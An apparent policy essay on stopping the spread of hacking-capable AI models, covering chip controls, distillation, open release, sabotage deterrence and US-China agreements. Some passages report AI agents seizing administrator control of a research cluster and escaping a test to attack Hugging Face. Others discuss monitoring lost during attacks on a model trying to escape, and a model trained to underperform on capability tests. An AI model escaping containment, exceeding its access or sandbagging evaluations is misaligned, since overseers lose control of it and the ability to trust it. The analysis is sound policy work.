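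One way to do this is to build an approved model's design and weights into the chip's circuits. Training overwrites a model's weights millions of times, so a chip with fixed weights can run the model but can't train it, unlike an ordinary AI chip, which loads weights from memory and can change them. Companies already make some chips for particular models, but the market is limited because customers want a newer model within months. A pause on new models would remove that problem. Governments would phase out ordinary AI chips as the fixed-weight ones came into use, and researchers could keep some training chips at internationally governed sites for declared work.

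This proposal would affect more routes to proliferation than any other chip proposal. Once the old chips were gone, anyone who had stolen a model's weights, or downloaded or distilled an unapproved model, would have no fast chips to run it on. Countries would also have a reason to comply, because they would keep the economic benefits of existing models.

The professors believe such a pause could last for a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved three-fold a year, the slowest of the rates considered earlier, the compute needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 243 in five years and about 59,000 in ten. A model that took 200,000 chips at the start would take about 820 after five years and three or four after ten. They rely on nobody being able to hide hundreds of thousands of chips, but a government could easily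 hide 820. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need a lot of compute to discover better methods. But progress would have to slow enormously for the pause to last ten years.

Existing chips are a problem from the first day. The professors admit the pause might fail without a thorough census of them, and a country that expected others to hide chips would want to hide some of its own. They also admit the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists.

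Fixing a model's weights in chips also makes safety flaws harder to correct. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an ordinary model can retrain it, but if the weights are fixed in millions of chips, it can only add filters around the model or replace the hardware. Approving a model for these chips would be almost as hard to reverse as publishing its weights, and a model good enough at programming to be worth building into chips would probably also be good at hacking.

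### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, which lets a developer get around the chip shortage by using someone else's expensive training. In Mallaby's example of the saving, American developers paid physicists with doctorates to write problems and worked solutions, while a follower can get similar material by asking the model trained on them.

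Training the student means matching its probabilities to the teacher's. For any question, the teacher gives each possible answer with probability *p*, and the student with probability *q*. Training penalises the student by −log *q* for each answer the teacher gave. On average this penalty equals H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*), where H(*p*) depends only on the teacher and D(*p*‖*q*) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. D(*p*‖*q*) is zero only when the two match, so reducing the penalty makes the student imitate the teacher. A developer who could see the teacher's full probabilities would need fewer examples, but ordinary text is enough if there is plenty of it.

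Imitation works best on the kinds of questions the developer thought to ask. Long hacking operations are harder to copy than short exercises, because the student model also needs to learn how the teacher model recovers from mistakes over hundreds of steps. This may help explain AISI's finding that open models lag further on long attacks. McGuire also pointed out that distillation replaces only part of training and none of the compute needed to run the model.

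In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it did not deliberately train its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, although web pages in its training data contained some.

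Anthropic's figures are good evidence that somebody harvested answers, but outsiders have not seen the account data that led Anthropic to name those three companies. The figures also don't show how much the copied answers improved any particular model. A Chinese model that calls itself ChatGPT is weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of ChatGPT's writing. The companies making the accusations also compete with the accused. Mallaby, who thinks Western developers are right to worry, told The Wire China that he was not sure distillation counts as stealing.

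Anthropic's numbers also show why detection is difficult. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. A developer looking at one account would see nothing odd. It has to notice that thousands of accounts share payment details, network addresses or timing, or that their questions follow the same pattern. It can then close them, but resellers open new ones. Developers can also hide a model's detailed reasoning and show only a summary, which gives a student model less to learn from but makes it harder for honest customers to check the original model's work.

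Detection will therefore hinder distillation more than prevent it. Withholding the strongest model from the public works better, because distillation requires access to the model's answers. Mallaby reported McGuire's argument that this would also make the chip controls more effective, since a developer that cannot distil has to rely more on its own compute. Withholding that model would not prevent distillation from open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines without an account.

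### Checking customers

Checking the customer is the only control that deals directly with paid access. A developer can ask for identity documents, a payment card and the name of an employer, then monitor the account's activity. It can also offer different versions of a model to different people. In February 2026, OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which let security workers verify their identity to get fewer refusals. In April it released a version of GPT-5.4 trained to help approved defenders with work that the ordinary version would refuse.

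Developers enforce these checks themselves, and governments have done little to require them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Banks have had to verify their customers' identities for decades, and money launderers still open accounts. AI developers' checks will probably have similar results, especially since no identity check will catch an attacker using the stolen account of a real security company.

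Filters block many honest users partly because malicious requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 hacking-related requests is malicious, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones. Any filter for a rare offence has this problem. Hacking filters disproportionately block security workers, because testing a defence requires writing the same exploit an attacker would. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it accepted a filter that blocked harmless requests more often.

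Vetting can reduce the damage, because a developer can relax the filter for people it has checked. But vetting favours employees of large companies over independent researchers, who have found many serious flaws but have no employer to vouch for them. A researcher in Nigeria or Vietnam may find it even harder to get approved. If developers want defenders everywhere to benefit, they will need a way to vet individuals by their record of reporting flaws responsibly.

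A large programme will also leak. If 1,000 organisations have the less restricted version and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker into its account, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Such a breach is much less serious than a theft of weights, because the developer can close the account. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut off the attacker in the Mexican case, as Mallaby noted in the podcast. But a developer can cut off an attacker only after somebody notices the attack, so logs and quick response matter more than a perfect list of customers.

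### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these controls on customers. Removing the safeguards by further training costs almost nothing compared with the original training, according to the advocacy post *We need a hardware moratorium now*. The post is right that the models available now cannot resist this, but too pessimistic in claiming that no line of research is even promising. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and AISI filtered biological weapons material out of a small model's training data, and the model then resisted a good deal of later training on the subject. Such filtering would be harder for hacking, because so much of the skill comes with programming.

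Open release is the easiest of these activities to detect because the developer announces it. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, so limits have to be enforced before publication, which only the developer's own government can do.

The case for publishing is nevertheless strong for most models. A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers without sending its source code and network plans to a foreign company. It can also keep working if that company goes bankrupt or its government intervenes. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 18 days in June, security teams that depended on it had to find a replacement, while teams running downloaded models were unaffected. Open models are also cheaper to use and give countries outside the United States and China more say in how they use AI.

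Open models also allow better scrutiny, because outside researchers can examine them without the developer's permission and report what they find. The study of Blackwell patterns in Chinese models, for example, was possible only because the developers had published the weights. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency weighed these benefits against the risks and recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. Its reasoning was sensible for the models of that year, none of which could take over a company's network.

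Defenders of openness also argue that regulators should consider only the extra harm a release makes possible. If three comparable models are already public, restricting a fourth achieves little. That is correct, but it also means that nearly all the harm comes from the first release at each level of capability, and each developer has an incentive to claim that somebody else is about to make that release.

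Most of the benefits of openly releasing a model as good at hacking as Mythos are available in other ways. A trusted company can run the model for hospitals, and evaluators can inspect the weights on the developer's premises. But users would still depend on that company, which is a serious drawback after the events of June. This is another reason to delay open release until defenders have made their repairs, rather than ban it permanently.

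American law makes even a delay difficult. McGuire, who agrees that open release of powerful models is a problem, warned that restrictions would raise free-speech questions. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights, which people cannot read. McGuire added that the political system had barely begun to consider the question. Mallaby objects that an American ban would achieve little if Chinese developers kept publishing equally capable models.

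### What Beijing may do about its own models

China may face this choice soon. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The options Reuters described were to keep future models inside China or not release them to the public.

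Beijing has voiced support for both openness and restriction. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping praised openness but called for monitoring, early warning of risks and measures to keep AI under human control. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 openly that month, with no sign that officials had examined it closely. China already requires developers to register public models, but the checks focus on political content. A ChinaTalk writer noted that the government did not appear to test new models for hacking or biological capabilities.

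Three ChinaTalk staff members put the chance that Beijing would allow an open release of the first Chinese Mythos-level model with little interference at 20, 35 and 45 per cent. Two of them thought a gradual release more likely, with ministries and large state companies getting the model first, and the third thought the two outcomes equally likely. They reason that the prestige China gains from open models is diffuse, while the harm would fall on a security service that does not want dissidents and criminals to have better hacking tools. State-owned companies with weak defences would be among the first victims.

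Commercial pressure also discourages open release. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have to pay for research, and some Chinese developers have already begun keeping their best models closed. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he did not know how much longer it could publish its weights.

The reported restrictions could still leave other countries exposed. Mallaby suggested that Beijing might limit a Mythos-level model at home but let developers publish it abroad, where it would mostly disrupt Western networks. This seems unlikely, because a published model would be back in China within hours. A more realistic worry is that officials will act only after the first dangerous release, because earlier releases did no obvious harm.

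### Which controls have to hold together

No single control covers every route. The table includes the security of weights because the other controls depend on it.

| Control | Building a model | Stealing weights | Downloading open weights | Distilling | Paying for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on buying and renting chips | Slow it, most of all for large models | Little effect | Little effect | Slow it slightly | No effect |
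| Location checks on chips | Expose smuggled chips | No effect | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Chips that only run approved models | Prevent it once old chips are gone | Make stolen weights hard to run | Make unapproved models hard to run | Prevent it once old chips are gone | No effect on approved models |
| Monitoring for distillation | No effect | No effect | No effect | Raises the cost | Catches some false accounts |
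| Customer checks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Raise the cost | Keep out careless attackers |
| Limits on open release | Little effect | No effect | Prevent it if every capable developer complies | Remove free teachers | No effect |
| Security of weights | Little effect | Slows or prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An actor will take the quickest route, so a policy delays it only by the shortest of the five delays. As long as open models follow the frontier within months, a criminal group's shortage of chips makes no difference. If governments prevented open release, the delay would be that of the next quickest route, perhaps a stolen account or a distilled copy.

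Keeping a hacking model from criminals therefore requires secure weights, customer checks, limits on open release and some defence against distillation, all at the same time. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 41 per cent. Chip controls matter much less for this purpose, except where they delay a developer that would publish its weights.

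Delaying a rival state also requires chip controls, including the limits on renting chips, because a state can afford to build its own model. Customer checks matter less against a state, except as a defence against distillation, and they will not stop an intelligence service for long.

The United States could impose nearly all of these limits on its own companies and much of the chip trade, but it cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. In late 2026, such a release was probably the quickest way for a criminal group to get a capability like that of Mythos.

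## Binding rival states by agreement or by threat

A state that can make its own chips and train its own models can acquire a dangerous hacking model without anyone's approval. American export controls may delay China, but not forever, and China has even less power to hold back the United States. Each can still try to influence the other by threatening to sabotage its projects or by offering something in return for restraint.

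### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that this threat deters such bids. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took the name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a rival has to stop a project before it succeeds, because afterwards the rival may be too weak to respond.

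If the United States were racing ahead, China would first have to observe the project. Satellites can find large data centres, but China would also need spies or hackers to learn what the Americans were training and how well it worked. China can probably do this now, because American laboratories have poor security. Learning about the project would be harder if the decisive advance were an idea that only a few researchers knew.

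China's leaders would then have to judge, early and on ambiguous evidence, that the project was destabilising, meaning that its success would leave China at America's mercy. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. Even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead, and dozens might survive for retaliation. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to attack a data centre.

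The sabotage has to cause a useful delay. Delaney lists the options from least to most severe. China could hack training runs, or secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and damage grid connections. It could assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles at data centres. At the extreme, it could use nuclear weapons, including one detonated high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent.

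Lastly, the American response has to stay limited. The president would have to see the attack as a warning about one project rather than the start of a war, and believe that slowing down would end the attacks. China would probably have to restrain its own developers too. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own.

### Delaney's odds

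Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the arguments for and against MAIM. He put a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this would happen.

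The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China carries out serious sabotage (0.7 × 0.6), and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.42 × 0.4). So for every three cases in which deterrence or sabotage leads to a slowdown, there would be two in which one nuclear power has attacked another and neither has backed down. Delaney's numbers are personal judgements, and someone who put 80 per cent on every step would get a 51 per cent chance of a slowdown and only a 13 per cent chance of such a standoff.

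Much of his doubt comes from the lack of a clear red line. A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI takes over research gradually and data centres grow one building at a time. The United States could expand so slowly that no single addition seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian drone must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. China could also begin with small attacks, which would show Washington where the limit was and leave time to negotiate.

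But a small attack works as a warning only if the victim knows who did it and why. Engineers whose training run failed might suspect a software fault for weeks. China could claim responsibility, but it would then lose the protection from retaliation that makes secret sabotage attractive.

A threatened state can also hide its project underground or spread the training of one model across many sites. Delaney points out that compute is still concentrated in a few places and that hardening it would take money and time, during which China might catch up. He is right about the present, but the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to start hiding and dispersing their compute. Dispersal would hurt non-proliferation, because every additional site that holds a copy of the weights is another place where someone can steal them.

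Even a very destructive attack might cause only a short delay. Losing 90% of its compute would set a developer back by about two years at most, according to the earlier estimates of training efficiency. A government could shorten the delay by pooling the surviving chips in one national project. A rival that relied on bombing would therefore have to be ready to bomb again every year or two.

Cyberattacks, the cheapest kind of sabotage, may also stop working when they matter most, as a state gets close to cyber-superintelligence. That state could use its model to find and repair the flaws in its own networks, leaving its rival to choose between physical attacks and doing nothing. Missile attacks are especially dangerous because the long-range missiles that China could fire at the American mainland normally carry nuclear warheads, and an American officer watching one approach could not tell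 that it carried conventional explosives.

### Why a weak threat encourages haste

The threat of sabotage can make a project more dangerous, because it gives managers a reason to skip safety tests and finish quickly. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering and stopping the project. If the project takes twelve months, it has a 28 per cent chance of finishing (0.9¹²). If its managers skip safety tests and finish in six, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

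A much stronger threat could deter a government from starting at all. If the rival had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project each month, even a six-month project would finish less than 2 per cent of the time, and a sensible government would not begin it. MAIM is therefore safest when sabotage is nearly certain to succeed, and Delaney's odds are far below that. Governments already hurry for fear of losing the race, so supporters can reply that the threat adds only a little pressure. But that fear can ease if the rival slows down, whereas a state that expects an attack has reason to hurry until its project is finished or safely hidden.

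### American discussion of military options

American strategists have discussed sabotage too. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. One option it describes for a state that has fallen behind is to sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Lead author Jacob Stokes, who worked in the Obama administration, writes that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*).

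Stokes's "final option" is to attack with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice and the most likely to escalate. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* also quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". At an online event, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should study when Washington might want to disrupt a Chinese project. He also wanted officials to work out what intelligence would justify such measures. In these passages, he ranks the options by danger and calls for planning. They don't support TechRadar's headline, which presents bombing as his advice.

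Stuxnet gives some support to his view of cyberattacks. This malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran's response stayed well short of war. But Iran was far weaker than its attackers, whereas China could retaliate against American power and water systems.

The intelligence problem is harder than Stokes's critics or supporters usually acknowledge. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, although inspectors knew what chemical shells and centrifuges looked like. A Chinese AGI might be a file on servers that also run a shopping site, and attacking those servers would harm people with no part in the project. TechRadar notes that American military systems went offline after Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres, which shows that an attack on commercial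 computing can also become an attack on the armed forces.

In Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentator called talk of such strikes on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the idea could pass from think tanks into American policy. Although a state newspaper has every reason to make an American report sound alarming, Chinese planners have to consider that possibility too. The obvious precaution is to hide and disperse their best projects, which would leave Washington knowing less about the laboratories it worries about.

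### What sabotage does to containment

Sabotage can help non-proliferation if it prevents a careless developer from training a dangerous model. Once the weights exist, an attack could easily make matters worse. Bombs destroy chips, but a backup stored elsewhere survives, and staff in a damaged laboratory may rush copies to whatever servers they can find. The attack may also destroy their monitoring tools, making it easier for a model that was already trying to escape to succeed.

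A cyberattack is less visible but affects containment more directly. To ruin a training run, intruders need control of the computers that run the model, which the developer also uses to monitor and restrain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster without help from a foreign intelligence service, and a backdoor left by saboteurs could help other agents do the same. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the Pentagon from trusting them. A secretly altered model would be harder for its developer to predict.

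The designers of the Stuxnet worm intended it for one Iranian plant, but it spread to around a hundred thousand computers, and other hackers could study it. Physical attacks have also had mixed results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger secret programme that was harder to monitor than the reactor had been. Inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

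MAIM also conflicts with good security. Delaney notes that someone who wants the threat to work might advise laboratories against RAND's highest security level (SL5), so that rivals could see their progress and sabotage it without missiles. That would leave the model weights within reach of a determined foreign intelligence service. A laboratory could in principle stop at SL4, which should keep out criminals and probably North Korea but leave an opening for a top-priority Chinese operation. But nobody can set security that precisely, and cheap hacking models would let weaker attackers use openings that once only a great power could.

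*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, proposes that the United States become more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, however quickly AGI arrives, instead of choosing between racing and sabotage. This would reduce the fear on which MAIM depends, because a government that expects its armed forces and power grid to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. The same measures help against criminals, although they take years and poorer countries may not be able to afford them.

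Even if threats produced a stand-off, it might not last. Delaney thinks its stability "depends crucially on verification", since a state that cannot check on its rival will be tempted to break out first. Deterrence may lead two governments to negotiate, but they would still need an agreement.

### Trading chips for help against proliferation

Sebastian Mallaby believes American chip controls have largely failed. He proposes that the United States trade them for Chinese help in keeping dangerous AI from third parties such as terrorists, criminals and rogue states. China would get chips it wants in return for cooperation that Washington cannot obtain by force, above all on open release.

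Washington may get more by trading away its chip controls now than later, because Chinese companies will need American chips less each year if Huawei improves. The controls may already be worth less than American negotiators suppose. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy. Beijing would presumably want the newer chips that Washington still withholds, and those would help Chinese developers most.

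The exchange is also uneven, because China would keep the chips after delivery but could stop cooperating at any time. Delivering the chips in instalments is an obvious safeguard. If the United States licensed a two-year supply month by month and China broke the agreement after six months, China would have a quarter of the chips and lose the rest. This works only for breaches that the United States can detect, so a Chinese laboratory that quietly neglected its security would keep receiving chips.

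Bessent's view shows how far the Trump administration is from such a deal. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. On this view, chip sales help the attacker. Mallaby answers that Chinese models will be good enough to cause harm with or without those sales, so it matters more whether Beijing controls who gets the models. They disagree partly about how much longer chip controls would delay Chinese models, which nobody can measure precisely.

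### A pause for defenders

An agreement could instead require a defensive pause whenever a model crossed a set threshold of hacking ability. For a fixed period, developers in both countries would not release comparable models or train stronger ones, while defenders used the new model to find and repair flaws. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, as assumed earlier, a three-month pause would halve the number still open when attackers got a similar model.

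The benefit depends on who pauses. If only the leader stopped, followers would use the time to catch up and defenders would gain nothing. If every capable developer stopped, the leader would keep its lead, which makes this kind of pause easier for Washington to accept than a general one. This kind of pause also has a fixed end, so companies would know when they could sell again.

But developers would decide when to run the tests, and a developer that feared a pause might avoid testing or train its model to do badly. Tests would have to run automatically at agreed points during training. The two governments would also have to agree on who could use the model in the meantime. Chinese and American banks run much of the same software, so repairs to Linux or Chrome would protect both. But neither government is likely to give the other's engineers a tool that could find weaknesses in its own power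 stations. Each would also be tempted to keep some of the discovered flaws for its own spies.

### What rivals could verify

Some promises are easy for a rival to check. Others would require inspectors to see things that no government shows to an adversary.

| Promise | How the other side could check | What it might learn in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish dangerous weights | Watch the public sites where developers post models | Nothing secret, unless it has to test an unpublished model |
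| Not to pass chips to third parties | Compare a registry with unannounced visits | How many chips the state has, and where |
| Not to start a large training run | Measure power use and data traffic, then check samples of the work | Training methods and commercial plans |
| To protect stored weights | Visit the site and watch attempted thefts | How the defences work, which would help a thief |
| Not to use a model for hacking | Investigate attacks afterwards | Little, because the attacker can hide its identity |

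Inspectors can sometimes learn enough without going inside. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could similarly measure the electricity entering a data centre and the data leaving it. These readings would show that the site was busy, but might not distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for millions of customers.

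Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a more precise check in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were processing. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this on sealed computers that reported only whether the record was accurate. But both countries would have to trust the chips and the sealed computers, and each would suspect the other of tampering with them.

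Random inspections can catch a cheat without covering every site. If five of 100 registered data centres were breaking the rules, inspecting 20 at random would include at least one of the five about 68 per cent of the time. Four such rounds in a year would raise that to 99 per cent if the same five kept cheating. This assumes that inspectors recognise any violation they see and that every data centre is on the register. Secret sites cannot be chosen for inspection, so intelligence agencies or records of chip sales are needed to check that the register is complete.

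As training becomes more efficient, a violation will need fewer chips, so inspectors will have to look for smaller sites. An agreement could keep up by lowering its limits each year, but this would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection. Verification is therefore most useful for gaining a few years and would be a poor basis for a permanent ban on training.

### The record of nuclear non-proliferation

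In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons and probably had its first before the treaty opened for signature, so only three of the nine have joined since then. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

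This is a much better result than Kennedy expected, but it is only partly due to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Most members probably didn't want nuclear weapons anyway, so their compliance is weak evidence that a treaty can stop a government that wants them badly.

American alliances also explain much of why nuclear weapons did not spread further. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s but ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, after the United States threatened to withdraw support. The United States also made Taiwan end its nuclear weapons work, with help from a scientist who was a CIA informant. Britain and France built weapons despite being American allies.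 Sweden, which had no formal alliance, gave up its plans in the 1960s.

An equivalent offer for AI would be American help in defending an ally's computer networks, reliable enough that the ally saw no need for its own hacking model. This would take more work than promising to retaliate for a nuclear attack, because a hospital's software needs repairs every week, while the promise can go unused for decades. The June 2026 ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models damaged confidence in such help.

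Security promises have also lost some credibility. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government considering whether to give up a powerful model will know that history.

The nuclear record supports a policy that combines a treaty with supply controls and protection for states that forgo the capability. It offers much less guidance on restraining two great powers that already have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from adding thousands of warheads. They limited their arsenals through separate agreements, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

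### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Trade took up much of both summits, but they also agreed to improve communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the September meeting, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would tell the other about AI incidents that affected national security.

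The two leaders accepted the idea. Each government announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two statements together. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on Trump's term.

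In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. The exchange on testing would help non-proliferation most, since Chinese checks on new models have concentrated on political content.

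The next summit was in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting of 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on the 19th, the day American limits on renting chips took effect. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the new chip rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the official Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

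Bessent told CNBC afterwards that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This was the main result on AI that he described. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to decide what counts as a major operation and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in five seconds counts as involved.

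The understanding resembles a 2024 statement in which Washington and Beijing affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers more kinds of operation than that statement but leaves out the main danger to civilian networks. A state could keep a person in charge of every major attack and still let a hacking model escape from a test or let someone steal the model's weights.

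Trump told APEC leaders in a speech that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling. He and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan, in War on the Rocks (2026), classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and be less secretive so that neither starts a war by mistake. Arms control limits what states may build or do, usually with some way to verify and enforce the limits. The dialogue and the incident channel do not restrain either country's AI or alter the balance between them, and they have no verification or enforcement. The unwritten Shenzhen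 understanding is only a statement of intent because it lacks definitions and checks, though it sounds more like a limit than the other two do.

Lonergan thinks arms control for AI is unlikely for now. Cheating would be hard to detect in a technology with so many civilian uses, and neither government wants to reveal what its models can do. Both are also unsure how much military advantage AI will bring, so they are reluctant to give any of it up.

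Her historical examples show that modest measures can be useful. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging warnings, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information required by the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

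An AI channel could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might well have suspected the National Security Agency. Washington could have used the channel to explain quickly that a company had lost control of a test. But Washington can share only what it knows. OpenAI raised its own alarm eight days after the break-in began, so for the first week American officials could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. A useful channel therefore needs laws that make companies report escapes within hours.

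Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance what evidence must accompany a warning, such as the time of the escape, the network addresses the model used and the steps taken to stop it. The evidence would reveal something about the developer's systems, but much less than an inspection would.

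### What a common interest in stopping terrorists covers

Rivals have cooperated against the spread of weapons even when they would not limit their own. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa built its bombs anyway, so the cooperation delayed the programme but did not end it. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously required every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The five permanent members could agree to this easily because it did not limit their own arsenals.

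The United States and China could reach a similar agreement on AI. Each could make the theft of model weights a serious crime, share warnings about gangs that use AI models for hacking, and track chips that disappear from warehouses. They could also compare ways of securing laboratories and catching fraudulent customers. Neither country would have to reveal its best model or slow its research.

An agreement limited to non-state actors would leave out what the United States and China each fear most from the other. Neither government would stop using models for espionage or preparing attacks on the other's infrastructure. The line between state and criminal hackers is also unclear. American prosecutors have repeatedly charged Chinese contractors with breaking into networks for the security services, and some of those accused also hacked for their own profit. The agreement would not formally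 apply to North Korea, a treaty ally of China whose state hackers steal money like a criminal gang.

The largest gap is open release, since an agreement to keep hacking models from terrorists would do little if anyone could download one. Yet Xi has made open-source AI part of his appeal to developing countries. The Daily Jagran reports that he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, with a shared cloud platform, as an alternative to costly Western systems. He could continue to support open release for nearly all models and make an exception for the few that can take over a well-defended network. Chinese security officials have their own reasons to want that exception. The two governments did not need a treaty to raise the question at the November dialogue, and either could begin by telling the other which tests it would run before allowing the open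 release of such a model.
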